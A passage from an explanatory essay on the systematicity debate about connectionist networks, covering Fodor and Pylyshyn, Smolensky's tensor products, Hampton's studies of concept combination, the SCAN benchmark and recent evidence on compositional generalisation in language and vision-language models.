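Conjunctive features prevent binding errors, but they don't explain systematicity, the fact that the ability to represent one combination comes with the ability to represent others. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are separate features with nothing in common, a network could have one without the other. It could then represent that John loves the girl but be unable to represent that the girl loves John.

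### How systematic is thought?

Some critics deny the first premise, that thought is systematic, and *Systematicity redux* defends the argument against them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples favour their case, since John and the girl can each love the other. It is less obvious that anyone who can think that a boy drank some milk can also think that the milk drank the boy.

Experiments suggest that people can combine concepts they have had no reason to combine before, at least when asked. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* describes how the psychologist James Hampton asked people to imagine a fish that was also a vehicle. Some imagined a saddle on its back, and others imagined a pressurised compartment implanted in it.

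Phillips and Halford argue that the debate depends on how systematic people are, and that researchers can measure this. They cite strong psychological evidence that people generalise from structure alone. In their simulations, two widely used kinds of network, feedforward and simple recurrent networks, did not generalise as well as people, but networks based on tensor products did. So the first premise seems sound for the cases they examined, but the tensor-product result counts against the claim that no network can account for this kind of generalisation.

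### Must systematicity follow from the architecture?

A connectionist could accept that thought is systematic and explain this as a result of learning. Children hear "John" as both subject and object, so a network that learns from similar sentences might learn to treat the word the same way in both positions. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, consider this explanation inadequate. They think systematicity holds as a matter of natural law, so a theory must explain why minds could not easily lack it, not just show that a network can be systematic. Hadley rejects this requirement and doubts that any existing connectionist system could meet it.

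Classical theories have trouble with this requirement too. Russin and colleagues describe a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might know 100 separate rules, one for each sentence. Both could store their knowledge as symbols, and both would understand the same 100 sentences.

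Evans proposed a way to distinguish a speaker who knows a rule for combining words from one who has a separate rule for each sentence, which is to teach both of them a sentence with a new name. The first speaker can then understand the other sentences that combine the name with predicates they already know, while the second understands only the sentence they were taught. Since the second speaker could also be using symbols, symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. A classical theory must also assume that the mind organises its symbols around reusable parts, just as a connectionist theory must also assume that training produces reusable features. Both assumptions are testable.

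### Constituents that are not physical parts

Smolensky's reply challenged the fourth premise. He argued that tensor products give a network genuine constituents without turning it into a classical symbol system. They can also represent the pair of beliefs about John and Bill. Adding both men to a single "agent" role would mix up the beliefs again. But as Aydede explains in *Language of Thought* (1997), the vector for a whole sentence can fill a role, such as "left half of a conjunction". "John loves Mary" can fill one half and "Bill hates Sally" the other, which keeps John paired with Mary.

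Fodor and McLaughlin objected that Smolensky had confused representing a structure with having one, because the constituents of a tensor product aren't present in it. They required a classical constituent to be physically present whenever the whole structure is, as the word "dog" is in the written sentence "dog bites man". The grid for that sentence in the earlier example has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and no row or column is the vector for "dog", (1, 0). If "dog" isn't present, they argued, it can't cause anything, so no mental process can respond to it.

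Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguished two kinds of compositional representation. A representation is concatenatively compositional if it physically contains its constituents, as a written sentence contains its words. It is functionally compositional if reliable procedures can build it from its constituents and recover them from it, whether or not it contains them.

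His example is a way of turning logical formulas into numbers. Suppose "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. The formula "not P" then gets the number

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

The number 1944 encodes a symbol numbered 3 followed by a symbol numbered 5, because 1944 = 2³ × 3⁵. Neither digit appears in 1944, but both can be recovered by counting how many times it divides by 2 and then by 3. Reversing the symbols would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864, so the encoding also preserves their order.

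Aydede describes a network by Jordan Pollack that can learn such a code. It has three groups of input units, a middle layer the size of one group, and three groups of output units. To represent "A and B", the network receives patterns for A, "and" and B, and learns to reproduce all three at the output. The pattern in the middle layer must contain enough information to recover them, although it is only a third as long. That pattern can serve as A in a new input, so the network can build representations of more complex formulas.

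Smolensky's grid shows that constituents of this kind can have effects. A later neuron that reads the first row with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 responds to "dog bites man" but not to "man bites dog", although no part of the network first extracts the vector for "dog". David Chalmers went further and trained a network to turn Pollack-style representations of active sentences into passive ones without first decoding them into their parts. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argued that only physically present constituents can have effects, and seem to have considered it obvious.

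### Does the meaning of a constituent have to stay the same?

Smolensky also expected a word's representation to vary with its context. Subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would give a different "coffee" from the one in "man with coffee". He thought a family resemblance between these versions was enough.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, because merely similar meanings would not guarantee the conclusion.

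A network with approximate constituents can reach reliable conclusions even though nothing guarantees them. Suppose a network compares two speeds with an error of up to 5 km/h. It will put turtles, rabbits and Ferraris in the right order every time. With three horses whose speeds differ by 2 km/h, it might judge the first slower than the second, the second slower than the third, and the third slower than the first. Such a network should therefore reason well when differences are large and become inconsistent when they are small. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection shows that it can't be perfectly logically consistent, but doesn't settle whether people are.

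### An alternative or an implementation?

If a network does have constituents, classical theorists can say that it merely implements a language of thought. Aydede partly agrees. In his view, a system has a language of thought if its complex representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, however the system physically stores the constituents. On this view, if tensor products work as Smolensky hoped, they are a new kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one.

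This doesn't make them an implementation in the programmer's sense, where each operation of a program corresponds to a definite set of operations in a lower-level language. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected more simply that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations, so the use of structure could not divide the two sides. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution didn't work.

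This disagreement is partly about what to call a language of thought and partly about how the two kinds of system behave. In *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues argue that human thought needs continuous vectors as well as compositional structure. A symbol system can build "lockable" from "lock" and "-able", and can distinguish the two meanings of "unlockable" ("impossible to lock" and "possible to unlock"). But its symbols for "lock" and "fasten" are unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. A network that gives the two words similar vectors generalises from one to the other automatically.

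Similar vectors are easier to confuse, and vision-language models do make more binding errors when objects share features. A classical theory could account for such errors by adding noise to its symbols, but it doesn't predict them.

Smolensky and colleagues thought transformers had a weakness: attention links words to one another, but no vector records this pattern of links for the rest of the network, so it disappears once a layer has used it. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors suggest that this view is too pessimistic, because these vectors record links between words in a form that later layers use.

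### The typical pet fish

Fodor had a separate argument about what the constituents of thought could be. Many psychologists think of a concept as a prototype, a collection of features that are typical of its members but not necessary. Birds typically fly, sing and build nests, and on this view an animal counts as a bird if it has enough of these features. A network might represent a concept in a similar way, as a combination of simpler features.

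*Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) describes Fodor and Ernie Lepore's argument that concepts can't be prototypes. They argued that concepts must be compositional, because otherwise nobody could understand new thoughts, and that prototypes aren't compositional. For example, a typical pet is a cat or a dog, and a typical fish is a cod or a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

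A defender of prototypes could reject either premise. Hampton gives evidence against the first, at least if compositionality means that a combined category contains exactly the things that belong to both categories. He asked 36 people which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, he asked the same people which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, an activity should qualify only if it is both a sport and a game.

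People didn't follow this rule. They accepted 54 per cent of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25 per cent of those they had called games but not sports. If they had simply been inconsistent, they should have made the opposite error about as often, but they rejected only 11 per cent of the activities they had put in both categories.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other categories. In one, by Martin Jönsson, participants watched a video of a man who was clearly smoking but hardly walking. All of them agreed that he was smoking and 39 per cent agreed that he was walking, yet 70 per cent agreed that he was "smoking and walking", which is close to the average of the other two figures. If participants had accepted the combined description only when they accepted both parts, the figure could not have been higher than 39 per cent, apart from random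 variation.

### Pooling features

Hampton's explanation is that people pool the features of both concepts and check whether a thing has enough of them. Suppose each concept has three features, and a thing needs at least two of them to belong. The combination then has six features, and a thing needs at least four. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature passes the combined test, although it has too few game features to be a game.

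This gives a simple measure of how often pooling fails. Six features have 64 possible combinations of present and absent, and a thing belongs to both concepts in 16 of them. The next table compares three possible detectors.

| The detector requires | Patterns accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of the 6 pooled features | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| At least 5 of the 6 pooled features | 7 | 0 | 9 |
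| At least 2 of the 3 from each concept | 16 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that adds up all six features and applies a threshold will produce either false alarms or misses, depending on the threshold. The neuron for red squares had the same problem, because very intense red alone could activate it. A network can avoid this by checking each concept separately and then requiring both. People apparently don't do this, so a network that pools features might match human judgements better but be worse at logic.

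Even a perfect test for whether something is a pet and whether it is a fish doesn't identify the typical pet fish, because pooling the two concepts' features keeps some that no longer apply and can't add new ones. Hampton asked people to list and rate features of pets, birds and "pets which are birds". Pet birds lost "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds, and they gained "live in cages" and "talk", which people hadn't listed for either concept. Most features were more predictable than these. Across several pairs of categories, a feature's importance for the separate concepts predicted its importance for the combination, with a correlation of about 0.8.

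Hampton proposes that people start by pooling the features of both concepts, then remove those that conflict and add others. Some additions come from experience, as with pet birds, and others from reasoning. For example, one participant who was asked to imagine a bird that was also a kitchen utensil drew a woodpecker whisking eggs with its head, and noted that it would need no electricity but would be unhygienic.

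This answers Fodor and Lepore only in part. It shows how the prototype for pet birds can depend on the prototypes for pets and birds, but the idea that pet birds live in cages comes from knowledge about the world, so the parts and their arrangement alone don't determine the combined prototype. Fodor and Lepore could accept all of Hampton's data as evidence about how people judge examples and still maintain that the concept "pet fish" contains only "pet" and "fish". Hampton replies that a theory of meaning has to explain what ordinary speakers think words apply to.

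To build "pet fish" from the features of "pet" and "fish", a network needs inhibitory connections to remove "cuddly" and extra features, or some later computation, to add "lives in a bowl". Losing a constituent's features in a new combination therefore isn't always a failure of compositionality. For example, a representation of a pet bird would be less accurate if it still included migration.

### The SCAN tests

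Fodor and Pylyshyn argued mostly from examples. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the question about networks with an experiment called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. A simple grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*). For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times.

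Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The table shows the best accuracy they found for each way of dividing the commands.

| Commands left out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every longer command with "turn left", which the network saw only alone | 90.3% |
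| Every longer command with "jump", which the network saw only alone | 1.2% |

The last row shows the clearest failure of systematicity. The network had learned "jump" and could carry out "walk twice" and "run twice", but not "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because training had included the action of turning left in many other commands, such as "walk left". The command "jump" and its action had appeared only by themselves, so nothing in training led the network to treat "jump" like "walk".

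The near-perfect score for random commands can be misleading. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98 per cent of the commands, each test command without "and" still appeared in training about eight times on average, usually as part of a longer one. They grade such tests on Robert Hadley's scale of systematicity. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words that it has already seen in the same grammatical positions. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this inside embedded clauses, and strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where it has never seen them. The random test requires only weak systematicity, while the "jump" test is meant to test for strong systematicity, but without embedded clauses.

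### Learning to learn new words

Lake and Baroni later found a way to overcome most of these failures. In a 2023 study, they gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language whose nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for rules such as repeating a circle three times. The participants then translated ten new phrases and were right 80.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained a small transformer on 100,000 similar tasks. Each task had its own randomly generated language, so memorising word meanings didn't help. The network could succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples in the current task and recombining them. It was right 82.4 per cent of the time on the language that people had learnt. The researchers had also trained it to make some typically human mistakes, so a close match with human performance was to be expected.

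They applied the same method to SCAN. The network's error rate was at most 0.22 per cent on three tests with new combinations of words, including the one with "jump", but it got everything wrong on the test with longer sequences of actions. It had therefore become systematic but not productive, at least in this test.

The result shows that a standard network can learn to be systematic without built-in symbols. It is a weaker answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, who wanted the architecture itself to explain systematicity, because the same architecture could succeed or fail depending on the training tasks. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on text may have a similar effect on large language models, because predicting the next word often requires a model to use words in ways it has just read.

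### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug reported in 2025 that larger networks with more training data can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, even without special structure for the task. The improvement depended on the training data covering enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, a weighted sum of its activations could recover the constituents of the task, which suggests that success is associated with separately readable features.

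In the same year, Mondorf and colleagues tested models on puzzles that showed examples of individual changes to a shape on a grid, such as moving or rotating it, and then required a new combination of changes. A transformer with only 5.7 million parameters, trained in much the same way as Lake and Baroni's, did better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. The result shows that systematicity depends on training as well as size, but it is little evidence of what current models can do, because newer models have since overtaken these three.

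More recent evidence against full systematicity comes from vision-language models. Even the strongest ones that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes gave an answer that was true of the wrong object. These models can recognise colours and describe cars, so most of what they have learned is reusable, but they don't always track which features belong to which object.

Evidence for compositionality comes from inside language models. For example, Patel and colleagues found intermediate steps for questions like the one about Dallas, and Zhang and McCoy successfully fitted tensor products to new pairs of fillers and roles.

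Tests like SCAN are hard to run on large commercial models. To show that a model is strongly systematic, a researcher has to know that a word never appeared in a particular position in the training data, and few people outside the company know what that data contained. Invented words avoid this problem, but they test whether a model can learn a new word from its prompt, not how it represents the words it learned in training.

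### What a correct answer can prove

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which concerns how it represents things. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but SCAN and most similar tests measure only behaviour.

A correct answer is weak evidence of an ability if a simpler strategy would also produce it. Vegner and colleagues give an example from research on animals. An animal sees two red shapes and must choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue shape. The blue pair is correct because its members are also the same colour. Some animals learnt to do this, apparently by grasping the relation "same", but later experiments showed that certain animals were responding only to how much variety each set contained. The SCAN benchmark has a similar weakness,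 since other researchers found that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

Even when a test has no such shortcut, different representations can produce the same answers. Thorpe's local and compositional codes can both support correct answers about all 16 coloured shapes. Telling them apart requires testing something new, such as a fifth colour, as Evans's test does with sentences.

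A model may have systematic representations and fail to use them, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks them. For example, CLIP can hardly tell an image's correct caption from one with the colours swapped, although its image and caption vectors both record which colour goes with which object.

Probes can detect a property that has no feature of its own. A stronger test is to replace a supposed constituent and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of "Texas" with those of other places, and its answers changed correctly. But they had to activate the representations of places outside the United States more strongly, which suggests that the role filled by "Texas" is less general than a variable in a computer program, where any value fits equally well.

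Experiments like this can show that a particular model reuses its constituents, but not that it had to. Theorems such as Lippl and Stachenfeld's come closest to the law that Fodor and McLaughlin wanted. Their theorem specifies how a model with a fixed representation must respond to new combinations, and it implies that the model must fail on some tasks.
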